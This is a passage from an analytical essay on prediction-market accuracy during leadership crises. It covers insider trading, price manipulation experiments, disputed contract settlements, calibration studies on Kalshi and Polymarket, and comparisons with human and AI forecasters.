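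Another objection is that insiders drive away the traders who make markets accurate the rest of the time. A dealer who offers to buy and sell shares will lose money to people who already know the answer, and has to recover it from everyone else. Suppose the dealer thinks an event has a 5.5% chance, a fifth of customers know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. To break even, the dealer has to sell Yes shares at about 8 cents and buy them at about 3.7. A careful outsider who believes the true chance is 7% would have bought at 5.5 cents but won't buy at 8, so the price won't reflect that person's research.

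Traders can lose real money to an insider even when the loss is hard to see. Van Dyke's lawyer Zach Intrater asked who would receive restitution and said, "You can never figure that out." The blockchain should at least show which accounts sold the shares to Burdensome-Mix, and together those sellers lost about as much as the buyer gained. But some might have sold to another buyer at nearly the same price, so it is hard to say how much of their loss the alleged insider caused.

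So far the evidence that honest traders are leaving is weak. After the Maduro trade made headlines in January, people still bet tens of millions of dollars on Nvidia's next chief executive in November. But trading volume is a poor test, because gamblers may stay after the best forecasters have gone. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that forecasters need some reward for their work, because nobody would pay to gather information if prices already reflected everything. This argument justifies profits for someone like Edwin Dorsey, who says he studied public clues about Nvidia, much better than it justifies profits for people who already knew secrets through their jobs.

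Insiders in government may also be able to influence the outcome. A contract that expires on 31 January gives an official who holds Yes shares a financial reason to prefer an operation in January over a safer one in February. Nobody has accused Van Dyke of affecting the timing of the raid. Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman, told Schwartz that insider trading by officials corrupts "the government itself". Within days of the raid, Torres introduced a bill to bar government employees from trading a contract if they had relevant non-public information or could reasonably obtain it.

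Such a rule would be hard to enforce. A former CFTC lawyer told Schwartz that the agency would struggle to police widespread insider trading with its current resources and that most of its leads come from whistleblowers. The Maduro operation involved 150 warplanes flying from 20 locations, according to the Associated Press, so many people must have known something about it. Most of them evidently did not bet, or the price would have been far above 8.5% on Friday night.

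## Manipulated prices and disputed settlements

Unlike an insider, who wants to buy before the price moves, a manipulator trades to move the price and may accept a loss to do so. In a crisis, a chief executive's allies could buy shares in his return so that wavering employees, or a director who checks the odds before voting, think he is winning. Supporters of a coup could buy shares in its success to discourage soldiers from resisting.

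*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) recounts that in 1916 Democrats accused their opponents of sending money to Wall Street to worsen Woodrow Wilson's betting odds. The Democrats thought farmers in upstate New York would hesitate to vote for him if he seemed likely to lose.

### Why other traders should correct the price

Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening and a manipulator pushes the price of a Yes share from 20 cents to 35. Anyone who knows the true chance can buy No shares for 65 cents that are worth 80 cents on average, an expected return of 23%. That profit, which comes at the manipulator's expense, should attract traders who push the price back toward 20 cents.

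*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) describes a model in which the other traders don't know what price the manipulator is aiming for. If they know which way manipulators push on average, they allow for it, and the average push has no effect. The remaining uncertainty makes research more profitable, so more people do it, and prices can become more accurate than they would be without a manipulator. The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* compares manipulators to "noise traders", who lose money to better-informed people because their bets have nothing to do with the value of what they buy.

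Traders can correct a manipulated price only if some of them can become better informed, which outsiders rarely can when a few directors decide in secret. The correction also takes time, and the board may vote first.

Another difficulty is that a sudden purchase might come from an insider. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, include this in their model by letting traders learn from the price. A trader who believed the chance was π before seeing a price p now believes

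π′ = λp + (1 − λ)π,

where λ measures how much she trusts the price. If she thought the chance was 20%, sees a price of 35% and has a λ of 0.5, she now believes 27.5%. She will still bet against the manipulator, but less heavily. If every trader has a λ of 1, nobody corrects the price at all. Insider trading therefore makes manipulation easier, because each well-publicized leak gives traders a reason to trust the next unexplained jump.

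### What happened when researchers moved prices

Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. They assigned each market at random to one of three groups. In one group they bought enough Yes shares to raise the price by five percentage points, in another they bought enough No shares to lower it by five, and they left the third alone. The bets contained no information, so any lasting gap between the first two groups had to come from the bets themselves.

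The price distortion started at ten points and shrank to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Prices recovered faster in some kinds of market than in others.

| Feature of the market | Share of the distortion gone after a week, with the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
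| Number of traders at or above the median | 33% | 17% |
| Total trading at or above the median | 31% | 19% |
| Number of comments at or above the median | 31% | 16% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, but all the differences are in the direction the model predicts. More traders bring more money to correct a mistake, and a forecast on another site gives them something to compare the price with. But the features were not assigned at random, so something else about busy markets might explain their recovery.

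These markets were very small, with 27 traders on average. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than 200 points (then worth $2 in donations to charity) to move by five percentage points. They later repeated the experiment with money at stake, in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. Moving each price by four percentage points cost $15.72 on average. Prices again recovered partly, but a gap remained on every day they measured.

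An earlier experiment was much more reassuring. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* describes 11 planned trades that one of its authors made in 2000 on the Iowa Electronic Markets' presidential contracts. A digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index determined which party's contracts to buy. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in those contracts, and took place late in the evening, when few people were watching. On average, half the effect on prices disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve.

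Iowa also had two linked contracts, one on who would get the most votes and one on each candidate's vote share. When the experimenter traded in only one, the price of the other barely moved, which suggests that traders did not mistake the purchase for news. When he traded in both, as a real insider probably would, the effect lasted about a day.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Iowa had about a thousand active traders concentrating on a few contracts, while Manifold's users were spread over thousands of questions. Eleven trades are also too few to reveal a small distortion that lasts for weeks. Rhode and Strumpf's evidence from the New York betting market of 1880 to 1944 falls between the two. They found 19 episodes in which newspapers reported accusations of outright manipulation. In presidential races, prices typically returned to near their earlier range within a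 couple of days, but the effects seemed to last longer in state and city races. Because these were only accusations, some of the price changes may have had causes other than manipulation.

A crisis contract can resemble either experiment. Many people were watching Nvidia's succession contracts, and they could compare prices on two exchanges. A contract on an obscure company, opened that morning and listed nowhere else, is closer to the Manifold markets. Even heavy trading may not fully protect a market from manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a five-point distortion could last longer in a very large market, because undoing it is expensive and a costly bet looks more convincing, but nobody has tested this.

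### Misleading a decision-maker

In a laboratory, researchers can give someone a motive to manipulate prices and then measure the damage. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, had eight people trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader had a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Ten or more forecasters watched the trading and invested according to what they thought the asset was worth.

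Without a manipulator, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all eight clues was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders had more cash. Then the researchers added a manipulator who knew the answer, held a third of the money in the market and earned more when forecasters invested wrongly. The correlation fell to 0.02, so forecasters could learn almost nothing from the price.

The experiment was designed to favor the manipulator, who could not lose money by trading badly, and each version ran in only one session. It still shows that other traders can fail to correct prices when one person has enough money and no interest in profit. A government fighting a coup might fit that description. Deck and colleagues also found that offers waiting to be accepted remained informative, because the manipulator mostly affected completed trades. Current bids and offers are therefore useful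 alongside the last price when a reader suspects manipulation.

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied a setting closer to a boardroom. Four "managers" watched eight people trade and then voted on a policy. Each manager gained 400 points if the group chose the right policy, lost 400 if it chose a wrong one, and gained 100 if it kept the status quo. A manager with a probability q of being right should vote for a change only if 400q − 400(1 − q) is more than 100, so q must be above 62.5%.

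With no manipulators, the highest price pointed to the right policy more than 90% of the time. With two, it did so 75% of the time when everyone knew they were present and 68% when people knew only that they might be. Both figures are above 62.5%, so following the price would still have been worthwhile. But the managers often ignored it or voted for something else, and on average they earned less than if they had never looked at the market.

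When managers thought there might be manipulators but there were none, they still earned 37% less than they could have with the right policies. Someone who wants to stop a board from acting on a price may therefore only need to spread a plausible rumor that somebody has manipulated it.

### The French trader in 2024

In October 2024 Donald Trump's price on Polymarket rose well above what the polls suggested. *The Wall Street Journal* traced much of the rise to about $30 million in bets. *Polymarket users have wagered $3.2 billion on the outcome of the election* (Confino, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that attributed the late-October rally to just 1% of users. Many people suspected an attempt to make Trump look like the winner.

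The buyer was a French trader who called himself Théo and used several accounts. He told the *Journal* that he had no political aim and believed that polls underestimated Trump. He had paid for his own polls, which asked people how they expected their neighbors to vote, in case some Trump supporters were unwilling to admit their choice. Trump won, and Théo made tens of millions of dollars.

Winning the bet doesn't settle the trader's motive, since a manipulator who backed Trump would have been paid too. The private polls are better evidence, because they were very useful for deciding whether to risk $30 million but of little use to someone who only wanted to move the price. The pace of buying can also be a clue. A manipulator gains from a fast, visible jump in the price, whereas a trader who expects to be right would rather buy slowly to keep it low.

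Often there is no such evidence. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, analyzed individual trades in the 2012 presidential contract on Intrade, an earlier exchange, where other researchers have seen an apparent manipulation attempt. A partisan who wrongly expects a victory and one who only wants it to look likely may place the same bets. The motive matters less to a reader than how much of the price depends on one person. Théo's purchases improved the forecast if his polls were good, but they also made it depend more on his judgment than the term "the market" suggests.

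### From a brief price move to a news story

On 15 October 2004, George W. Bush's price for re-election on the exchange TradeSports fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes after one trader sold heavily. The price returned to near its old level within minutes, so the attack failed by the usual test of whether a price change lasts.

But newspapers, including *The Wall Street Journal*, covered the price move. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that the trader invested $20,000, a tenth of the price of a full-page advertisement in the *Journal*. Buying the shares back immediately would have cost a little over 10% of the investment, so the publicity may have cost only about $2,000. The coverage also mentioned the suspicious trading, which a manipulator would presumably have preferred to avoid. Newspapers might have reported a smaller move as ordinary odds.

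A manipulator can change a headline most easily by pushing a price across 50%. The simulation study *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that a small error near 50% can reverse the apparent winner. A move from 48 to 52 cents carries almost no information, but it can change a headline from "expected to go" to "expected to stay".

In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) measured how often price moves end up in the news. They matched 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 with 6,990 English-language articles and found 918 sentences quoting the odds of an identifiable market. They also found 44,976 "dislocations", moves of at least five points accompanied by unusually heavy buying or selling in one direction.

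News outlets quoted a market's odds about a third more often after a dislocation than in that market's ordinary weeks. The price moves may not have caused the coverage, since a resignation rumor, for example, could attract both traders and reporters. The pattern held for politics, finance, sports and cryptocurrency, but not for technology, perhaps because journalists already cover technology companies' announcements directly.

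A typical five-point move was accompanied by about $22,000 of one-sided trading. In the least prominent fifth of markets, a move took about $5,200 and had a 0.55% chance of being followed by a press citation within a week. In the most prominent fifth, it took about $57,000 and had a 6.9% chance. Dividing the cost by the chance of a citation gives $0.7 million to $1 million per cited move at every level of prominence.

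A political campaign, a company fighting a takeover or a government could afford that. The figure probably overstates the cost, because manipulators still own their shares afterwards and can sell them. Each citation could also be far cheaper in a crisis. If reporters are already looking for odds on whether a chief executive will keep the job, the chance of a citation might be 50% instead of 7%. At $22,000 a move, each citation would then take about $44,000 of trading. These are my assumptions rather than measurements, but they suggest that an average over ordinary weeks is a poor guide to the cost of manipulation in a crisis.

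A distorted price can also remain in an online news article even if traders correct it within hours. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend that journalists report the exchange, the contract's wording, the time and the recent trading volume along with the odds. Readers could then see when a "45% chance" comes from one afternoon's trading by a few people.

### How token holders settle a contract

A price can also be wrong at settlement, after the event is over. On Polymarket's international exchange, the disputes described here went through UMA, the outside service that also handled the contract on Sam Altman's return. Somebody proposes an outcome and puts up a bond. If nobody objects within the allowed time, usually two hours, the contract pays out. Anyone who objects must also put up a bond, and repeated objections send the question to a vote among holders of UMA's digital token.

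Each token counts as one vote. The system rewards voters who side with the majority and penalizes those who don't. This is meant to lead people who cannot coordinate to choose the true answer, because they expect everyone else to choose it. But a voter who is sure the answer is No, and thinks most votes will go to Yes, does better by voting Yes.

Large holders make this worse. If one person casts 25% of the votes, the side they choose needs only a third of the remaining votes to reach half. Smaller voters who know this have a reason to follow the large one. The large voter may also own shares in the contract, and can then vote on their own bet.

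The best-known dispute was over a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine and the Trump administration would agree to a deal on access to Ukraine's minerals before April 2025. In late March no deal had been signed, and Yes had been trading at around 9 cents, but UMA's voters settled the contract as Yes. One large holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to refund them. The two governments signed an agreement on 30 April, a month after the contract's deadline.

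Defenders of the result could point to public statements that the two sides had agreed in principle. That argument is weak if the rule required an actual agreement, but "agrees" is looser than "signs", and negotiators often announce a deal several times. The large holder may have stood to profit from Yes, or may have expected others to vote that way. Either way, those who held No had paid about 91 cents for a correct forecast and received nothing.

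### Whether the raid on Venezuela was an invasion

The wording caused a different problem after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro. Traders had put more than $10 million into a Polymarket contract on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. For a "yes" settlement, its rule required a military offensive intended to establish control over some part of the country.

Buyers of Yes could reasonably call the operation an invasion in ordinary English, especially after Trump said that the United States would "run" Venezuela. But the forces left within hours and held no territory. Polymarket sided with No, explaining that a mission to seize Maduro did not by itself count as an invasion.

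I think the ruling fits the written rule better, though the headline suggested otherwise. The contract on Maduro's removal did not have this problem because its rule explicitly counted detention. Someone who knew every detail of the raid in advance could have been confident about that contract and still have lost money on the invasion contract.

### How doubt about settlement changes the price

A contract pays out when somebody rules that the event has happened. Let q be the chance that it really happens, a the chance of a Yes ruling if it does, and b the chance of a Yes ruling if it doesn't. Ignoring fees and waiting time, the fair price is

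P = qa + (1 − q)b.

The price equals q only if a is 1 and b is 0. For rare events, even a small b can greatly change the price. Suppose a coup has a 2% chance of succeeding and would certainly count if it did, but if it fails, there is a 3% chance that voters will rule that it succeeded. The fair price is 4.9 cents, and more than half of that comes from the risk of a wrong ruling.

The Ukraine price could have been misleading in the same way. Nine cents might have meant a 9% chance of a deal, or a 2% chance of a deal and about a 7% chance of a false Yes. In the second case, a reader who took the price as the chance of a deal would have been too optimistic. Traders who understood the voting system well had an advantage unrelated to any knowledge of Ukraine.

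Vague wording has a similar effect. If traders see a 1% chance of a full invasion and a 5% chance of a brief raid, and think a raid has an even chance of counting, the price should be 1 + 2.5, or 3.5 cents. That is too high as a forecast of an invasion (1%) and too low as a forecast of any attack (6%). Once a raid is public, the price reflects only how traders expect the contract's wording to be interpreted.

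Clauses about death can distort a contract's price even when everyone agrees on what they mean. Suppose a contract on a leader's departure pays $1 if the leader leaves alive by the deadline, but only the last traded price if the leader dies in office first. If each outcome has a 10% chance, the price P equals 0.10 + 0.10P, or about 11.1 cents. The leader has a 20% chance of being gone by the deadline, almost twice the probability implied by the price. The distortion matters most for elderly rulers and in wars, when death may be the most likely way for a leader to leave office.

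If a contract that counts any removal of a leader trades at 12 cents and one that requires a resignation trades at 4, the difference gives some indication of how traders expect the leader to leave office. If two contracts with nearly identical rules trade at very different prices on different exchanges, one possible reason is doubt about who will settle them.

### Bets by people who can cause the outcome

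Some traders can bring about an event instead of forecasting it. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words that people had been betting on whether anyone would say during the call. He told listeners that he had been following the market. In a few seconds he decided the outcome of other people's bets, though the stakes were small and nothing suggests that he had bet himself.

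On Manifold, the users who create markets usually settle them too, so a creator can decide an ambiguous case without affecting the event itself. In a market about a company, a director with the deciding vote or an employee who can delay a product launch might control the event.

A trader profits from causing an outcome if n(1 − c) is greater than everything they give up by causing it, where n is the number of shares and c is their average price in dollars. For example, a director who buys 80,000 Yes shares on a chief executive's dismissal at an average of 25 cents spends $20,000 and makes a profit of $60,000 if the dismissal happens. This would rarely persuade a wealthy director to dismiss someone the company needs, but it could matter when the vote is close or the director is undecided.

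The incentive to influence an outcome is strongest for unlikely events. A dollar spent on Yes at 5 cents earns $19 if the event happens, while a dollar spent on No at 95 cents earns about 5 cents if it doesn't. People who can cause a surprise therefore gain much more per dollar than people who can prevent one. Changing a date is also easier than changing a decision. Moving an announcement from Friday to Monday may cost the company nothing, yet it can change how a contract that expires on Sunday settles.

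Heavy trading helps protect a price from manipulation, but it also lets insiders place larger bets unnoticed. The contract on Altman's return was too small for a director to make a large profit without moving the price and attracting attention. The contracts on Nvidia's succession were large enough to hide a much bigger bet.

Accuracy tests can't detect the problem either. If a director buys Yes and then casts the deciding vote for a dismissal, the price rises beforehand and the forecast gets a better Brier score, even though the bet helped to cause the dismissal.

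Exchanges can ban people from betting on outcomes they control, but to enforce the ban they have to know who those people are and who trades for them. Limiting each customer's stake is simpler. The Iowa exchange's limit was $500. At 5 cents a share, that buys 10,000 shares and allows a profit of at most $9,500. This limit, like PredictIt's, also keeps one rich trader from dominating the price, but it stops a well-informed trader from putting in enough money to correct a wrong price.

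## Accuracy and speed across thousands of contracts

The Altman, Huang and Maduro cases became famous because a leader fell, and each had only one outcome, so they cannot show how well calibrated prices are. Studies of thousands of contracts can avoid both problems, but most of those contracts are about elections, sports and cryptocurrency prices, which may have little in common with a boardroom dispute.

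The exchanges' own accuracy figures are weak evidence that their prices predict crises. Fan and colleagues note that Polymarket reported 90.4% accuracy one month before settlement, counting a price as accurate if it was on the correct side of 50%. Most of its Yes/No markets settle No, so a Yes price below 50% would usually count as accurate.

### Political prices are too close to 50%

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested calibration on 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. For each group of trades, Le estimated a and b in the equation

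ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the price and P is how often contracts at that price paid out. If a is near zero, a slope b of 1 means that prices match frequencies. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, so favorites win more often than their prices imply and long shots win less often. A slope below 1 means that prices are too extreme.

The table shows some of the slopes for Kalshi. The last two columns use the politics slope to convert a price into an expected frequency, with *a* set to zero.

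| Time until the contract closes | Slope, politics | Slope, sports | Political contract at 20¢ | Political contract at 70¢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 hours | 0.93 | 0.96 | 22% | 69% |
| 3 to 6 hours | 1.32 | 0.90 | 14% | 75% |
| 12 to 24 hours | 1.48 | 1.05 | 11% | 78% |
| 2 to 7 days | 1.83 | 1.04 | 7% | 83% |
| Over a month | 1.73 | 1.74 | 8% | 81% |

Sports prices needed little correction except when the contract had more than a week to run. Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every stage on both Kalshi and Polymarket. The exception, between one and three hours before closing, seems to come from an unusual mix of contracts in that period.

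Interest on tied-up money can explain some of the distortion in contracts with months left, but not a slope of 1.48 on the last day. Le suggests that traders with strong opposing convictions may keep political prices near the middle, but the data cannot confirm this.

The problem was worse in large trades on Kalshi. In politics, the slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 shares and 1.19 for trades of a single share. At those slopes, an event priced at 70 cents would happen about 81% of the time in large trades and 73% of the time in single-share trades. This is surprising because people with good information have a reason to bet heavily. Everyone sees the same price at a given moment, so the difference must come from which contracts the large traders chose and when they traded. On Polymarket, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

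I would not apply these corrections to a crisis contract. Le's political category combines elections with government policy, and the slopes within it vary widely. They range from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the Electoral College, but from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration, which are probably closer to a contract on a leader's departure. So a reader can't tell whether to move the price of a departure away from 50% or towards it. Biden's chance of withdrawing was priced at 19% the day before the debate, and applying Polymarket's average political slope of 1.45 would have lowered it to 11%.

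Readers can't tell which row of the table applies to a live price, because a contract on a departure may close early if the leader leaves. Le also leaves out trades below 5 cents or above 95, including many of the prices seen before a surprise, such as the 3 cents for Huang's return by the end of November.

### Whether something happens and when

Fan and colleagues compared contracts on the same event with different deadlines to estimate that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerns timing. The price of the contract with the latest deadline gives the chance that the event happens during the whole period. Dividing an earlier contract's price by that price gives the chance that the event happens by the earlier deadline, if it happens during the period. On 21 February, a contract on a US strike on Iran by 28 February traded at 20 cents, and one on a strike by the end of the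 year traded at 75 cents. These prices imply a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) that a strike would come by 28 February if it came that year.

They then score the forecast by the logarithm of the probability that traders gave to what actually happened, where a score closer to zero is better. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the score splits exactly into two parts. The strike came on 28 February, so if that was the first deadline,

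log₂(0.20) = log₂(0.75) + log₂(0.27), or −2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9.

The first part scores whether the strike happened and the second scores when. The study compares the second score with that of a forecast that spreads the 75% over the rest of the year at a constant daily rate. That forecast gives the first week only a 3% chance and gets a timing score of −4.6. So prices that day contained a good deal of information about when the strike would happen.

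Prices were less informative on most days. Over 12,573 daily readings of such sets of contracts, prices added 0.25 bits of information about whether an event would happen, compared with its base rate. They added only 0.04 bits about when, and the margin of error for that figure includes zero. Nearly all the timing information came on days when traders already thought the event at least 50% likely. When they gave it less than a 20% chance, prices predicted the date less accurately than a constant daily hazard rate would have. Contracts on a leader's fall are usually below 20% before trouble becomes public, so this result gives some support for using a constant hazard rate during that period.

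Accuracy also varied with the kind of event. One day before the first report, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but 32 cents for military strikes and ceasefires. Dismissing a chief executive is more like a military strike, because a few people decide in private and have reasons to keep it quiet. Markets correctly predicted 56% of all events a day ahead, but that rate is probably too optimistic for dismissals. The overall rate rose to 78% one minute before the first report, although the researchers may have missed some earlier reports.

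Warnings about the next week are more often right when they are based on a seven-day probability calculated from all the deadlines, rather than on the price of one contract. If any probability of 50% or more counts as a warning, the price of the first contract expiring at least a week later caught 43.5% of the events that happened within seven days, but only 24.1% of its warnings were right. The seven-day probability caught far fewer events (18.8%), but 44.5% of its warnings were right.

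The average Brier score was 0.062 for the single contract and 0.033 for the full set. An event followed within a week on 3.9% of the days, so someone who always forecast 3.9% would have scored about 0.038. The full set did only slightly better than that, and a reader who mistook the single contract's price for a seven-day forecast would have done much worse.

### How fast prices react

To tell whether a price reacts fully to news, researchers need to know how far it should have moved. Angelini and De Angelis (2026) addressed this problem using NBA games in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* They matched minute-by-minute Kalshi prices from 1,438 games to a record of every play. Their model estimated each team's chance of winning from the score, the time left and the pregame price, but not from the live price.

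Prices moved in the right direction within a minute. A three-point shot raised the scoring team's price by 3.7 cents on average, and taking the lead raised it by about 4.5. But when the model's estimate rose by ten percentage points, the price rose by only about 6.4 in the same minute. For every ten points that the price lagged behind the model, it made up about two over the next five minutes.

That figure rises to 4.6 points after subtracting later changes in the model's estimate. The lower figure is safer. If the model briefly overestimates a team's chances and then lowers its estimate, subtracting the change makes a correct price look like it was catching up. Errors in the model could also exaggerate the initial shortfall.

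In heavily traded contracts, prices adjusted more fully to conspicuous plays, such as three-point shots and lead changes, than to less visible ones. In thinly traded contracts, the same conspicuous plays left larger shortfalls in the price adjustment. Traders could not easily profit from the delay, because buying at the offer price and selling at the bid lost money on average.

This last result probably applies to boardroom crises too, since trading costs discourage people from correcting a price whatever the news is about. When Nvidia confirmed Huang's return, the news was clear, many people were trading, and prices reached at least 97% within minutes. The price of a small-company contract could take much longer to adjust if the gap between bid and offer were ten cents.

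The 6.4-point figure does not carry over to boardroom decisions, because traders cannot watch a board vote the way they can watch a basketball game. They have to judge reports from unnamed sources instead. Suppose a newspaper reports that a board has decided to dismiss its chief executive, and such reports prove right 70% of the time. The price should rise to 70 cents, and then to a dollar when the company confirms the news. This may look slow in hindsight, even though the price was right at both stages. Without an independent estimate of the correct price, researchers cannot tell a slow reaction from reasonable doubt.

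### Whether more trading makes prices better

Heavy trading does not guarantee a better forecast. Fan and colleagues found no sign that contracts with more trading gave earlier warning of geopolitical events. In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) were able to assess 679 of Polymarket's 1,000 largest contracts. They ranked the contracts by trading volume, number of transactions and number of traders, and counted a price as accurate if, a week before settlement, it was within 25 points of the outcome.

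By that standard, prices were accurate for 152 of the 171 most popular contracts (89%) and 363 of the other 508 (71%). When the contracts are weighted by money, accuracy is 65% for the popular group and 73% for the rest, mainly because traders put so much into the 2024 presidential election. A week before that election, Trump's price was about 67 cents. That may have been an excellent forecast, but it counts as inaccurate because the test partly measures how predictable the question was.

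One of the popular contracts that failed the test was on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February 2026. A week before it settled Yes, it traded at 1.9 cents, while a contract on a US strike by the same date traded at 17 cents. Traders saw some risk of an attack but almost none that Khamenei would be gone by then.

Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, compared Brier scores with trading conditions in 1,019 settled markets. The number of trades had no detectable relationship with accuracy, but forecasts were worse where trading was more one-sided. They measured one-sidedness on a scale from 0, where active buying and selling are balanced, to 1, where all trades go in the same direction. An increase of 0.1 went with a Brier score about 0.02 higher. But the typical value in politics was 0.996, so the measure can hardly distinguish political contracts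 from each other.

They also found better forecasts in markets with wider gaps between buying and selling prices. They attribute this to specialists dominating small markets, while big ones attract people who bet on a hunch. The questions may instead have differed in difficulty. Contracts priced at 2 or 98 cents are easier to forecast than one at 50, and the study's simple adjustment for the average price cannot account for that.

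Unusually large early bets were only slightly informative. The first trades in a market that were at least $100 and larger than 90% of its trades pointed to the right outcome 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for all trades. A typical sudden large purchase during a crisis would therefore reveal very little about the outcome, though a few such trades may come from insiders.

In the 2024 elections, Kalshi's small markets on House races were barely more accurate than a forecast of 50% every time. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the vote, and they drew less than $250,000 in total, less than traders bet on Altman's return to OpenAI on Polymarket. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* reports an average Brier score of 0.241 for Kalshi on these races, compared with 0.192 for 538's model (lower is better). The contracts were new as well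 as small, so thin trading may not be the only reason for Kalshi's poor score.

### Markets and other forecasters

A fair comparison uses the same questions at the same times, so it would be unfair to compare the final Metaculus forecast of Altman's return with Kalshi's last price before the announcement.

The best experiment comes from a tournament that US intelligence ran between 2011 and 2015. Over two seasons, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a prediction market or to state probabilities directly, on 261 geopolitical events. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov, 2017) reports that market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*, the most accurate forecasts came from combining the forecasts of teams of up to 15 people with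 an algorithm that gave more weight to forecasters with good records. The teams' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions, when a warning is most useful.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that automated markets, where a formula always quotes a price, were more accurate than ordinary markets, where each buyer needs a seller. The difference was particularly clear on questions with little activity. Overcoming Bias' *Elite-Only Financial Markets* gives the study's sample as 1,300 forecasters on 147 questions from the same tournament. One well-informed person can move an automated price without waiting for someone to trade with, which would help with an obscure boardroom question.

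These experiments compared people competing for a ranking, so they don't show what happens when traders can win or lose large sums. The 2024 presidential election allows a comparison with real money at stake. Over the same days, four large markets scored between 0.166 and 0.185 on the national result, and three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, which limits each trader's stake, scored 0.219. The large markets did better than the models, but only by roughly the difference between giving Trump a 58% chance and a 50% chance in one election. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven swing states, but Trump won all seven, so the states were far from independent tests.

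Repeated economic releases are a better test than one election. The same paper cites a 2026 study in which Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and unemployment were at least as accurate as a Bloomberg survey of economists. But economists and traders know when those figures will come out and have years of data to study.

AI forecasters have improved quickly. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists Brier scores from 2024 on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. The best language model without access to crowd forecasts scored 0.136, the general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) scored about 0.10. A year later, the system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. It was less accurate than prices in liquid prediction markets, but its forecasts combined with those prices were more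 accurate than the prices alone. The strongest models have advanced a great deal since then, so current systems may do better.

Newer tests compare AI systems with markets more directly. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adjusts a system's score on each market question for the market's own squared error, so that the system doesn't look good merely because its questions were easy.

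*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) demonstrates that a better Brier score doesn't always mean more profit. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and trades at 50 cents. One forecaster says 45% and another says 90%. The first is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, 0.26 against 0.33. But the first would buy No and lose 10 cents a share on average, while the second would buy Yes and gain 10 cents. A profitable trader, whether AI or human, can therefore be a poor source of probabilities.

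Showing that one forecaster is better than another also takes many questions. Suppose a market is always ten percentage points away from the true probability, on events that are close to even odds, and a rival always knows the true probability. The rival's Brier score is better by only 0.01 on average. Researchers would need about 800 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Sudden leadership crises are too rare for that, and none of these studies compares Metaculus or Good Judgment with real-money markets on matched questions from 2025 or 2026, so for now there is no good basis for ranking them on such crises.

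### The missing study of leadership changes

None of these studies isolates sudden changes of leadership. Le's political category is much broader, and Fan and colleagues removed 16 events that concerned domestic politics or courts. They cite a 2016 statistical study by Beger, Dorff and Ward of irregular leadership changes, which separates the conditions that put a country at risk from those that affect the timing but does not use market prices.

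A suitable study would begin with a list of leaders drawn up in advance, such as the heads of the 500 largest listed companies and of every national government. Researchers would record prices for all of them on fixed dates, perhaps the first of each month, because choosing dates by counting back from departures would leave out every leader who stayed in office. They would also need each contract's bid and offer, trading volume and rule, and the prices for all available deadlines.

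Most of these leaders have no contract, and traders often open one only after trouble starts. A single market covering a whole group can help, because it puts a price on people who may stay as well as on the favorite to go. *Prediction markets had a great election night* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract on who would leave Trump's Cabinet next. On 6 November, traders gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a 31% chance and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles 24%, with a 27% chance that nobody would leave before 2027. However, this market had drawn only about $190,000.

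Researchers would have to date each departure by the first public report, because Nechepurenko found that political and regulatory news typically comes hours or days before settlement. Departures may be easier to date than regulatory decisions. In Nechepurenko's check of 50 contracts, two attempts at dating each event agreed on the exact date for 79% of military and corporate events, but only 36% of formal regulatory decisions. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) includes a public set of dates for 2,052 markets, which could be a starting point.

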